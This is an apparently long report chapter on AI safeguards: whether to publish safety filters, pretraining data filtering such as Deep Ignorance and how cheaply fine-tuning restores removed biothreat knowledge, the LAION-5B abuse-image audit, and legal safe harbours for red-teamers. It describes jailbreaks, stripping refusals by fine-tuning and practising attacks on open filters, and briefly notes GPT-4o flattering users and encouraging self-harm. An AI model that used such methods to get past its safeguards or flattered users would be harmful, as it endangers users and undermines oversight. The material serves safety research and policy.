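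Secrecy also makes defenders' work harder. If a weakness in Anthropic's filter comes from the way it generates training data, other companies that follow the published method may have the same weakness. Researchers who could study the filter directly might find the cause and warn them. Without access, researchers have to either wait for Anthropic to explain the weakness or rediscover it in each new filter.

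### The comparison with cybersecurity

The case for sharing often rests on experience with security software. *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source*, by Cable and Black, who led the US cybersecurity agency CISA's work on open-source software, sets out the consensus that open tools help defenders more than attackers. François and colleagues later cited this consensus.

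The two officials were writing about tools that both attackers and defenders use. A program that scans a network for unpatched computers helps the owner fix them and helps an intruder break in. An attacker has little use for a safety filter except to practise getting past it. The officials also argued that attackers often get such tools anyway. That is less true of a filter that exists only on its owner's servers.

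Encryption designers can routinely publish their methods and invite attacks because the security depends on a separate secret key, which users can replace if it leaks. A published filter has no such key. Its weights determine what it blocks, so anyone who has them can look for what it misses.

Fixes to an open filter are also harder to distribute. Anthropic can update its hosted filter for every Claude user at once, while old copies of an open filter keep running until their owners replace them. Many ordinary programs reduce this problem by updating themselves or warning their users, though a folder of model weights usually does neither. François and colleagues count control over updates as an advantage of open tools, but an owner who neglects updates leaves the filter open to attacks that a newer version has blocked for months.

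Finding the repair can be difficult. A programmer who discovers a bug in open-source software can often point to the faulty lines and propose new ones for the maintainers to read and test, but a filter's weakness may be spread across billions of weights. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Open-Access AI* (2024) that outsiders can't confidently contribute improvements to a model without its training data, because they can't predict what else a change will affect. They can fine-tune the model but can't rebuild it without the original flaw.

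Even the owner of the data can't fix a learned weakness as neatly as a bug. Sharma and colleagues recommend testing each kind of jailbreak separately, because a new version of a filter can improve overall while getting much worse against one kind.

US government guidance now reflects part of this difference. CyberScoop reports that CISA's 2026 guidance describes open-source software as no more or less risky than other software, and distinguished mainly by agencies' ability to check the code themselves. But AI models can carry an open-source licence without any published training data. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026) explains that the agency tells organisations to treat such models as proprietary software of incomplete origin. By that standard, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard belong with closed products. WildGuard has a better claim to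 the benefits of open-source software because it comes with its training data.

### Which harms favour which approach

Cable and Black distinguish between harms that the organisation running a model intends and harms it wants to prevent. Filters can help only with the second kind. Whether to publish a filter depends mostly on how hard people will try to get past it and how much damage one success could do.

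The case for keeping a filter private is stronger than the case for sharing it when the filter guards against weapons that could kill large numbers of people. The attackers who matter are likely to be patient, and one success could be catastrophic. Relatively few developers run models capable enough to need such a filter, so withholding it deprives fewer people of protection than withholding filters for other harms would. A company can still publish its method, as Anthropic did, and let selected outsiders test the filter.

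The case for sharing a filter is stronger than the case for keeping it private when the filter targets harassment, hate speech, self-harm or most other everyday harms. Most people who talk about these subjects aren't trying to defeat a filter, so it matters less that attackers can practise on an open one. A greater concern is that the filter may wrongly block people who write in a dialect or mention their religion, and researchers can trace such errors only if they have the weights and data. Many small developers also need such filters and can't afford to build their own.

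Fraud and prompt injection fall in between. Attackers can make money from them and will practise against an open filter, but any developer whose chatbot reads web pages or email needs a defence. A company can reasonably start with an open filter, fine-tune it on private examples and keep the result on its own servers. Some attacks developed on the public version will still work on the private one, so the company also has to watch its logs.

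Whether a filter is public or private makes little difference when the person running the model intends the harm. Anthropic can run its classifiers on every conversation with Claude because Claude runs on servers that Anthropic controls, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a filter.

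## Deep Ignorance: protecting models whose users can remove the filter

Better open filters help only the developers who choose to run them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its refusals with a modest amount of fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

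The publisher also cannot take back an open-weight release. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its closed model GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so a little retraining makes the model reveal it again. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), published in August 2025 by researchers from EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, tested a different approach. The researchers removed text related to biological threats before pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its knowledge, so that the model would not have that knowledge to reveal if someone removed its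 refusals.

### How the filter worked

The filter had two stages. The first checked each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from about 15,000 papers that experts had selected as relevant to biological threats. Any document with at least two of these terms went to the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. The first stage cleared more than 90% of documents, so the slower classifier had to process only the rest.

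O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to removing too little. Their classifier discarded a document if any part of it scored above about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their "strong filter" skipped the classifier and discarded every document the list caught, which was 8.4% of documents in the main training phase. Another version, which discarded only documents the classifier scored above 0.5, removed just 0.9%. Most of what the strong filter removed was therefore probably harmless. Such mistakes matter less in filtering training data than in a live filter, where each one blocks a user's harmless request.

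Deep Ignorance then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. The models had the same design and training settings and differed only in their safety measures. Building and running the two-stage filter added less than 1% to the computing needed to train a model. All the pretraining was done under a $476,000 computing contract, which is cheap for a company but more than most volunteer groups can afford.

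### What the filtered models still knew

To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The test is flawed because always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right. The researchers removed 405 questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the other options.

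The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score about 25% on the first two rows. The weak filter used the list alone for the main training phase and both stages for a final phase richer in scientific text.

| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| Threat-related biology, options rated separately | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
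| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.0 | 57.9 | 55.5 |

Filtering removed nearly all the measurable knowledge in the harder format, but in the ordinary format it removed only about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. General ability barely changed. The model trained with the weak filter has a higher average mostly because of one reading test, so that average is poor evidence that filtering improves a model.

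The unfiltered model also had little relevant knowledge for a filter to remove. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size that Meta trained on far more text, scores 64.6% on the same multiple-choice questions. The experiment doesn't show how much filtering would limit a model that learns as much as today's best open models.

### How much retraining restores the knowledge

In the central test, O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the expert-selected papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, far more than earlier studies had tried. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one at the end. For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to an unfiltered model. This method trains a finished model so that its internal processing breaks down on forbidden subjects. Its protection disappeared early in the attack. Fine-tuning on ordinary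 Wikipedia text was also enough to undo it, but gave the filtered models no threat-related knowledge.

In the University of Oxford's announcement, Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That is too strong, since the filtered models did learn during the attack. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the paper, claims only resistance to tampering and says that enough good data would probably defeat the filter.

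The attack was also cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) calculates that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50 in rented computing, and concludes that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. The filtered models hadn't fully caught up after one run, so the true cost may be somewhat higher, but a few more runs would still cost very little.

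O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing power is a weak barrier to attackers, and argue that data is a better one. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and they are only a harmless stand-in for dangerous material, which should be harder to collect. The argument is plausible for secret or tacit knowledge, but less so for the text that the filter removed, which came from public web pages and papers. An attacker could run a similar filter over the same pages and keep what it catches, though much of it would be useless. O'Brien's team published its code but withheld the removed documents as a precaution.

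Only one person has to do this work, because an altered model can spread to many users once somebody shares it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. They also note that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which restricts this kind of attack to well-resourced groups. The $50 estimate is for a far smaller model.

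### What later experiments found

Other groups have since confirmed that filtering works before an attack, but their results on retraining are less encouraging.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared removing whole documents from the training data with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. Removing words reduced medical knowledge more for the same loss of biology knowledge, and both methods became more effective as models grew. An unfiltered model could match the medical knowledge of their largest word-filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, with one 7,000th of the training computation. Matching the document-filtered model of the same size took about one 30th.

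Restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as much fine-tuning text for the word-filtered model as for a model treated with RMU, a method for erasing knowledge after training. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model. *Deep Ignorance* also filtered whole documents, but reported an advantage of more than ten times over methods applied after training. The studies used different subjects, models and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the size of the advantage clearly depends on the set-up.

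In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), at the Swiss university EPFL, found that a filtered model with about a billion parameters caught up after training on only 100,000 tokens of medical articles, about as much text as one book. They then used the removed documents as negative examples, following every 50 ordinary training steps with one that made the model worse at predicting medical text. This raised the amount needed to catch up about twentyfold, to 2.09 million tokens, with little effect on general text but some loss in biology. Glarou and Jaggi call these amounts small in absolute terms.

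Their measure partly explains why the figures are so far below 305 million. They tested how well a model predicts medical articles after fine-tuning on similar articles. A model could probably improve a lot on that test just by picking up the articles' style and vocabulary, whereas answering exam questions takes specific facts.

The sharpest criticism comes from Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, which co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*. They studied protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of text and can help design biological molecules. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Fine-tuning the largest model on the missing sequences restored its ability to predict viral proteins for $47 to $79. Most of the relevant sequences are public,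 so obtaining them is hardly a barrier in this field. The researchers conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the most dangerous data.

It is unclear whether larger models will be harder to restore. They were in the protein experiments, but in the EPFL study the text needed to undo filtering alone fell slightly, from 130,000 tokens for the smallest model to 100,000 for the largest. None of these experiments used a model with more than seven billion parameters.

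### When the information is in the prompt

Filtering training data can't prevent a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the summary in the prompt. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the summary, but came close to the unfiltered model when they had it. A person could get a similar result by connecting the model to a search engine.

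"Deep Ignorance" responds that someone with such a search engine could find the information without the model. That is true of a fact stated plainly on a single page. It is less reassuring for a project that requires combining and applying many papers, which is where a capable model would help most.

Circuit breaking covers part of this gap because it disrupts the model's reasoning about a subject even when the prompt contains the facts. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted questions accompanied by summaries and held up better against prompts containing worked examples. The two defences are worth combining because filtering is harder to remove, while circuit breaking still works when the attacker supplies the text. But every defence failed when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and then supplied the summaries.

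A company that hosts its own model can make use of the same weakness. It could train the model without dangerous biology and give vetted scientists a database of the missing material. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes another approach, in which developers train specialised knowledge into separate modules that they can include or leave out. In tests on models with up to five billion parameters, leaving a module out had nearly the same effect as filtering. A developer could release the model without the module and keep the full version on its own servers.

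### Harms that need no special knowledge

Removing abusive posts from training data leaves a model able to write harassment, because that ability relies almost entirely on knowledge that a chatbot needs anyway. A model that can write a persuasive letter and knows what people are ashamed of can write a cruel message, even if it has never read one. Filtering can also remove harmless posts in dialects that the filter misjudges, as the use of Perspective on training data suggested.

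O'Brien and colleagues tested this on two chatbots from another research group, one of which had been trained without toxic or otherwise harmful text. The filtered chatbot was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, but much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful replies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, and fails for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. This hypothesis is reasonable, but its support is limited because the chatbots had only 1.7 billion parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar distinction between broad fields of knowledge and narrower behaviours.

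A further experiment by Rathi and Radford helps explain the difference. They trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions but answer others. The model that had never seen medical words learned this better than an unfiltered one, perhaps because it only had to detect unfamiliar words. Abuse consists largely of familiar words, so a model without examples of it can't rely on that signal. When they removed whole documents, however, the resulting model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

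Self-harm is a mixed case because only some of the danger comes from factual information, such as which doses are lethal, and nurses and worried parents need that information too. The rest depends on how the chatbot responds. Removing conversations about suicide from the training data could make the chatbot less able to recognise a person in distress. For this harm, refusal training and live filters seem more suitable, although users can remove both.

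Hacking knowledge is similarly hard to filter out because, as Casper and colleagues note, attack and defence draw on closely related knowledge. Filtering best suits knowledge that is specialised, dangerous and of little use to most people, such as parts of virology. Few of the harms that chatbots cause every day involve knowledge of this kind.

### What the release made possible

EleutherAI's page for its baseline model, *deep ignorance unfiltered*, lists 18 models: one trained on unfiltered data and 17 with filtering or other safety measures. Most come with copies saved at many points during training. Because the filtered and unfiltered models are otherwise alike, researchers can attribute differences between them to the filter. Outsiders can't do this with a company's model because they have no unfiltered version to compare it with.

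*Bergson* (2026) describes software that traces a model's behaviour to individual pieces of training data. Its developers have already used it on the release to look for the text that brings the knowledge back. They fine-tuned the strongly filtered model on 130 million tokens, most of them from the WMDP papers, and estimated how much each token had helped it answer the biology questions. Leaving out the tokens they identified hurt the model's performance about 21 times as much as leaving out tokens at random. These results could lead to filters that remove less text, but they could also show an attacker which text to collect.

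Companies rarely publish enough for this kind of work. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI reported that one attempt at filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. The filter may have missed too much, or the model may have inferred the missing facts from permitted text. It is hard to tell which, because developers often don't document how much data they removed. EleutherAI attributes the lack of disclosure to competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits. It could publish its own methods because it had no product to protect.

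Developers filter training data, though often for other purposes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes removing sexual content and personal information, and defers filters for specific harms to future models. Developers of protein and genome models already commonly remove viral data.

As a different precaution, the makers of Apertus, a family of open models, disabled the refusals in copies of their own model before release and asked the copies for instructions for weapons that an attacker might build at home. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the copies complied, but that none of the recipes the testers examined was complete enough to follow or went beyond what was already on the web. The tests left out biological weapons, which the team considered too difficult to make at home. Any developer of an open-weight model can run this kind of test, whether or not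 it filtered the training data. A model with its refusals disabled is closer to what an attacker will have than one with its refusals intact.

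## LAION-5B: outsiders find illegal images in an open dataset

Outsiders can check how well a developer filtered its training data only if the developer publishes the data. LAION did this in 2022 with LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to captioned images on the public web. Developers use captioned images to train image generators, and Stable Diffusion, one of the most popular, was trained on images from parts of the list. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes the dataset's aim as democratising research on large models that combine images and text.

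LAION took the image links from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and used a model to discard captions that didn't match their images. It published no images, so anyone who wants to train on the dataset has to download each image from its original address. An illegal image on the list therefore ends up on the developer's machines.

### Matching images without viewing them

In September 2023, an outside party told the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the misuse of technology, that LAION-5B seemed to contain links to child sexual abuse images. The party had been unable to get anyone to act. David Thiel, the group's chief technologist, describes what followed in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. Other people had noticed suspicious captions but could not legally look for the images.

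Thiel's method kept the pictures away from the researchers:

1. He chose entries that seemed likely to be illegal and sent their links to PhotoDNA, which fetched each image and checked its fingerprint.
2. He passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity whose staff are allowed to view such material, and they weeded out the false ones.
3. He searched the dataset for entries related to the confirmed matches and put those through PhotoDNA too.
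4. He ran images that matched nothing through a classifier from the child-safety group Thorn, which can flag new material, and sent the top results to the Canadian charity.
5. He compared fingerprints already stored in the dataset with a list from NCMEC, the US reporting centre.

Thiel had to work from samples because PhotoDNA accepted five links a second by default, and checking the full list at that speed would have taken 37 years.

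The audit examined more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that the audit found 3,226 suspected abuse images, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008. That is about one confirmed image for every 5.8 million entries in the dataset. The true number was probably higher, since about 30% of the links Thiel checked no longer worked. His "gut feeling" was that it could be two to five times what he had found.

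### Eight months to repair the list

LAION learned of the findings from Bloomberg on 19 December 2023 and withdrew the dataset that day, a day before Thiel (2023) published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. LAION (2024) later complained that Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months and should have warned it first, as security researchers usually warn the maker of faulty software. The complaint is reasonable, because people could keep downloading the dataset all autumn, though an earlier warning would not have removed the copies people already had.

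LAION had also known of the risk. Its lead engineer wrote in a public chat that the team had tried to remove such links but "there's no guarantee all of them are out", according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse*. The filters LAION described publicly in 2021 relied partly on keywords, some of which Thiel thought were poorly chosen. "Underaged", for example, is a legal concept that an image model has little chance to learn. He believed a child-protection organisation could have helped LAION remove every known abuse image while it was building the list.

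LAION released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, a little over eight months later. It worked with the Canadian charity, Stanford and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and has them removed. These groups supplied fingerprints of abuse images, and LAION compared them with those it had computed in 2023 for its own entries, so it could delete the matching links without opening them.

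| Source of fingerprints | Fingerprints supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All sources, without duplicates | | 2,236 |

The two charities' lists account for at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links, so at least 1,089 matched only Stanford's list. Without the audit, LAION could have missed almost half of the links it removed, even if it had partnered with both charities. One likely reason is that LAION compared exact fingerprints, which change even when a picture is only resized, whereas PhotoDNA also recognises altered copies.

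LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the number of links to abuse images known to its partners, and estimates that more than half of those links were already dead. The true number could be higher, because an exact comparison could have missed altered copies of known images. The figure also excludes images that nobody had reported.

Thiel had expected just to delete the links to abuse images from the dataset, then realised that anyone could compare the old and new versions to get a list of those links. LAION therefore deleted many other entries too, about 65 million in one version and 176 million in a stricter one. The 2,236 bad links make up only one in every 29,000 deletions in the first version. People with old copies can use either new version to clean them without learning which entries were illegal. Access to both versions is gated.

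While the dataset was offline, a second outside group, Human Rights Watch, reported 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children. LAION confirmed only some of these but removed every link that matched.

### Whether openness helped

Thiel expected people to blame open models for what he had found. He pointed out that he could do the audit only because LAION had been open about its data, and he suspected that closed image generators had the same problem to varying degrees. No outsider could repeat his audit on the closed generators' training data.

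Amazon's case shows how this secrecy can hinder the removal of abuse images. In 2025 the company found a large amount of suspected abuse material in its AI training data and removed it before training. Amazon made most of the more than one million AI-related reports that NCMEC received that year, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), which carries an investigation by Bloomberg. But Amazon gave almost no information about where the files came from, and said it didn't have the details. NCMEC therefore could not trace the images or get them taken down, and told Amazon that its reports were unusable. In contrast, every entry in LAION-5B had a web address, so Stanford could report the images for removal.

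The lack of detail also misled the public. Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that Amazon sent 380,000 of these reports in the first half of 2025 under the heading "Generative AI", but none of the reported images was AI-generated. Many were probably not abuse images at all, because Amazon had deliberately set its matching threshold low. Journalists and lawmakers took the reports as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images, and the mistake went uncorrected for six months. Pfefferkorn blames both Amazon and the design of NCMEC's form.

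Amazon nevertheless checked its data against a list of known abuse images before anyone trained on the data, which LAION had not done. Google and OpenAI also scan their training data and have reported suspected material, and NCMEC says that companies other than Amazon gave it details it could use. A closed developer can evidently do this work well, but the public has to rely on the developer's own account of how thorough it was.

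Making a dataset open also doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it for illegal images. In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported on NudeNet, a dataset of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build nudity detectors. It contained nearly 680 images that the charity knew or suspected to be abusive or exploitative images of minors, roughly one in a thousand. The charity found more than 250 academic works that cited NudeNet, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Some of the tools meant to keep explicit images off the internet had therefore been trained on illegal ones. NudeNet had been available to download since June 2019, but for six years nobody had run the check that exposed these images.

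The models are harder to repair than the data. Thiel estimated that people had built thousands of models on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early version trained on a broad selection from LAION-5B, and said most of the harm came from these models, not from the list. Version 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face until the day before Re-LAION-5B came out. Runway, which had posted it, took it down days after a Berkeley researcher asked why it was still there, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway called the removal a planned retirement of old code.

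It is unclear how much the illegal images contributed to these models' ability to generate similar ones. Thiel's report says the images probably had some influence, but that a model can also generate such material by combining what it has learned separately about children and about sexual activity. Removing the 2,236 links before training would not have prevented that.

Researchers have studied the problem with a harmless substitute, pictures of a child wearing glasses. In *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025), Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University said that her team's model could still produce such pictures after the team had filtered out about 94% of the training images of children. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) uses the same substitute. Its researchers withheld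 their hand-labelled images so that nobody could use them to build a better collection of pictures of children.

LAION-5B is strong evidence that publishing data helps outsiders find harm, but much weaker evidence that it helps them undo it. By the time they could correct the dataset's list of images, other people had trained models on it and shared them, and nobody could recall those models.

### Why child-safety tools cannot be fully open

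Unlike the developer of a hate-speech filter, the developer of a classifier for child abuse images can't publish the training examples, because possessing them is a crime in most countries. Mithani reports that NCMEC is the only group in the United States with federal authorisation to handle them. Thorn's engineers therefore can't examine the images their classifier gets wrong. They wait for feedback from partners who are allowed to store and review the material, which slows each round of improvement.

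Organisations also restrict their lists of fingerprints, even when the matching code is open. Someone with a list could check whether a platform would recognise a file before uploading it. LAION has proposed mixing these fingerprints with many irrelevant ones so that researchers could clean their data with a shared list. That would hide which entries match illegal files, though someone could still learn that a file was not on the list.

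*CaseLinker* (2026), which describes software for studying case reports, points out that fingerprints cannot catch new images. AI is making this limit more important. The IWF found 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before.

Platforms need classifiers to find such material. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, platforms relied on very few, all of them opaque, before OpenAI published test results for its own.

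The law also restricts testing. The obvious way to find out whether an image generator can produce abuse images is to ask it for one, but if it produces one, the tester may have committed a crime. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says that the law blocked companies from running such tests or exposed them to serious legal risk, so they could not tell when their safeguards had failed.

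Some researchers avoid the problem by not generating any images. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, describe a method that feeds random noise into a model and uses the resulting internal activity to judge whether somebody has adapted it to produce abuse images. A site that hosts models could screen uploads this way. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) presents a test of this kind. The team developed it using legal adult images, and planned to delete both the images and the models trained on them because some of the people pictured might not have consented. Other teams will therefore have less to check the result against.

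Mai and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, leave open whether researchers should publish such detectors or give them only to vetted organisations. If a detector is public, people can adjust a model until the detector no longer flags it. The usual practice of warning a developer privately about a weakness doesn't work well here either, because people who run a service that sells fake nude images don't want to fix the problem.

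### Changes in the law

Britain has gone furthest towards making tests legal. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, lets ministers authorise organisations to test whether a model can produce abuse images. Ministers can attach conditions and charge fees, and testers who break the conditions may be fined. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that the government had technology companies and child-safety charities in mind. Mai and colleagues found that the scheme was not yet operating in November 2026. Once it is, volunteers like those at LAION will still need official approval.

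The Act also bans making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool meant for creating child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. According to a UK government factsheet, this targets people who optimise models for abuse, not developers whose models others misuse. Publishing a general-purpose open-weight model therefore remains legal. A website that unknowingly stores a banned tool for a user is protected if it removes the tool promptly after finding out. Cases will be harder when a model is found without advertisements, prompts or other evidence of what its maker intended. Mai and colleagues know of no prosecutions yet that could guide the courts.

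US law has changed less. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images after a valid request, but Mai and colleagues point out that no similar procedure exists for models built to produce images of a particular victim. A bill introduced in the US Congress (2025) would have the national standards institute write a framework for finding and removing child abuse images in training data, which LAION failed to do.

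American testers still have no federal protection, so they could face federal charges even in Arkansas, which exempts them from its own law. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks states for a safe harbour for good-faith prevention work, but this would also leave people open to federal charges unless Congress acted too. One fear is that offenders would pose as safety researchers to escape prosecution. Pfefferkorn suggested to Mithani that the protection could cover only a company's employees and contractors. That would exclude most impostors, but also independent researchers like Thiel who have no contract with the developer they are checking.

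## Testing closed chatbots from outside: legal protection and embedded assessors

Thiel needed no contract with LAION to audit its dataset. A researcher who wants to check a closed chatbot can usually only send messages and read the replies, as a customer would. Researchers have found serious faults this way. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many that outsiders discovered after release, including jailbreaks in languages with few speakers online and ways to remove a model's safeguards through the company's own fine-tuning service. But messages alone rarely show why a fault occurs, how often it affects real users or whether a repair has worked.

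### What messages can and cannot reveal

When a closed chatbot refuses a request, an outsider often can't tell which part of the pipeline was responsible. Longpre and colleagues point out that a filter may have caught the message, the model may have declined, or the website may have cut off the reply. With open weights, a researcher can run the model without a filter and see whether it still refuses. Tracing the refusal to its source also requires the training data, which is why researchers could measure Perspective's biases but not explain them.

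Testers can measure how often an attack succeeds when they try it, but the harm in real use also depends on how many people try it, and only the company can see that in its logs. A jailbreak that works half the time but is known to six people may do less damage than one that works 1% of the time and has spread through a large forum. Open weights don't help testers measure how widely an attack is used, because they come without logs.

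Checking a repair takes more messages than one might expect. Suppose an attack works in 12 of 100 attempts before an update and in 5 of 100 afterwards. That difference could be chance, and a tester would need about 250 attempts on each version to have a good chance of detecting a real drop of this size. Showing that the fault has gone is harder still. If the attack still works with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that $n$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would produce such a run of failures at least 5% of the time is

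$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 failures in a row, the attack could still work up to about 1% of the time. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 consecutive failures. Even then, the company may have blocked only the wording that the tester reported. An engineer at the company could say what had changed, but an outsider has to keep trying paraphrases. Thousands of attempts to break the rules look a lot like misuse to an automated monitor.

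### Bans, terms of use and legal threats

In early 2024, the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of safety testers' work, such as jailbreaking a model or getting it to produce hate speech. The companies could close an account for this without giving a reason. Longpre and colleagues know of researchers who lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withhold most of the details to protect them, so readers can't check how many cases there were or what led to them.

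In one case, an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures, and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. He lost hundreds of dollars in fees. The company also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open new accounts. Midjourney then added penalties for this kind of research to its terms, and warned users whose infringement cost it money that it would "come find You and collect that money".

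Researchers who test closed chatbots also risk being sued under US law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who exceeds their authorised access to a computer, and part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) lets it sue someone who gets around a technical protection. Companies have used such laws against ordinary security researchers. How the laws apply to a jailbreak is less clear, because it only involves typing prompts into an interface that the company provides. But OpenAI tried to get the New York Times's copyright suit dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

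The risk of a ban probably affects more people than the risk of a lawsuit, since a researcher who loses an account may also lose a tool needed for other projects. Longpre and colleagues report, from informal discussions among themselves and their contacts, that some researchers chose milder tests or shared their results only with friends. They acknowledge that this sample leaves out anyone who was deterred altogether. Many testers preferred Meta's Llama 2 because they could run it on their own computers, without an account that could be closed. The models with the most users could therefore receive less scrutiny than their reach warrants.

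### Two promises to good-faith testers

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue anyone who does good-faith research under its published rules, and waives any terms of service that would forbid the work. Under a technical safe harbour, it makes reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offers a transparent appeal and reinstates accounts it closed by mistake. In return, testers promptly report what they find, respect users' privacy and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

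Some companies already had safe harbours, but these mostly covered research on conventional security problems, such as ways to break into someone else's account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. The proposal would remove that right, because a company could otherwise withdraw protection from researchers whose results embarrassed it.

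One objection is that criminals will pretend to be researchers. This is a fairly weak objection to the legal promise, because protection depends on what testers did, which a court can examine afterwards. Someone who sold a jailbreak instead of reporting it would lose protection. The technical promise is harder to keep, because a company has to decide whether to allow messages as they arrive. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or non-profits vouch for researchers in advance, or reviewing suspensions after they happen. Vouching seems safer for tests that involve weapons, where wrongly tolerating an account could do lasting harm. Reviewing suspensions is probably enough for most other subjects.

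Neither promise can protect a tester from prosecution, so researchers who test image generators for child abuse material would still need changes in the law, like those in Britain.

Before the proposal was published, OpenAI saw an early draft and extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", though the scope remained unclear. Researchers had also petitioned for an exemption from the DMCA for studies of bias in generative AI. The US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, reasoning that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their platforms rather than from the DMCA. That reasoning makes the technical promise more important, since a copyright exemption would not have restored anyone's account.

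### Reporting a fault to everyone it affects

A year after the safe-harbour proposal, many of the same researchers turned to what happens once somebody finds a fault. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position: In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, made three requests:

- Testers should use a standard form for reporting flaws and follow agreed rules of engagement.
- Companies should run disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw, with legal protection for the people who report them.
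- The field should build shared infrastructure that passes each report to everyone it may affect.

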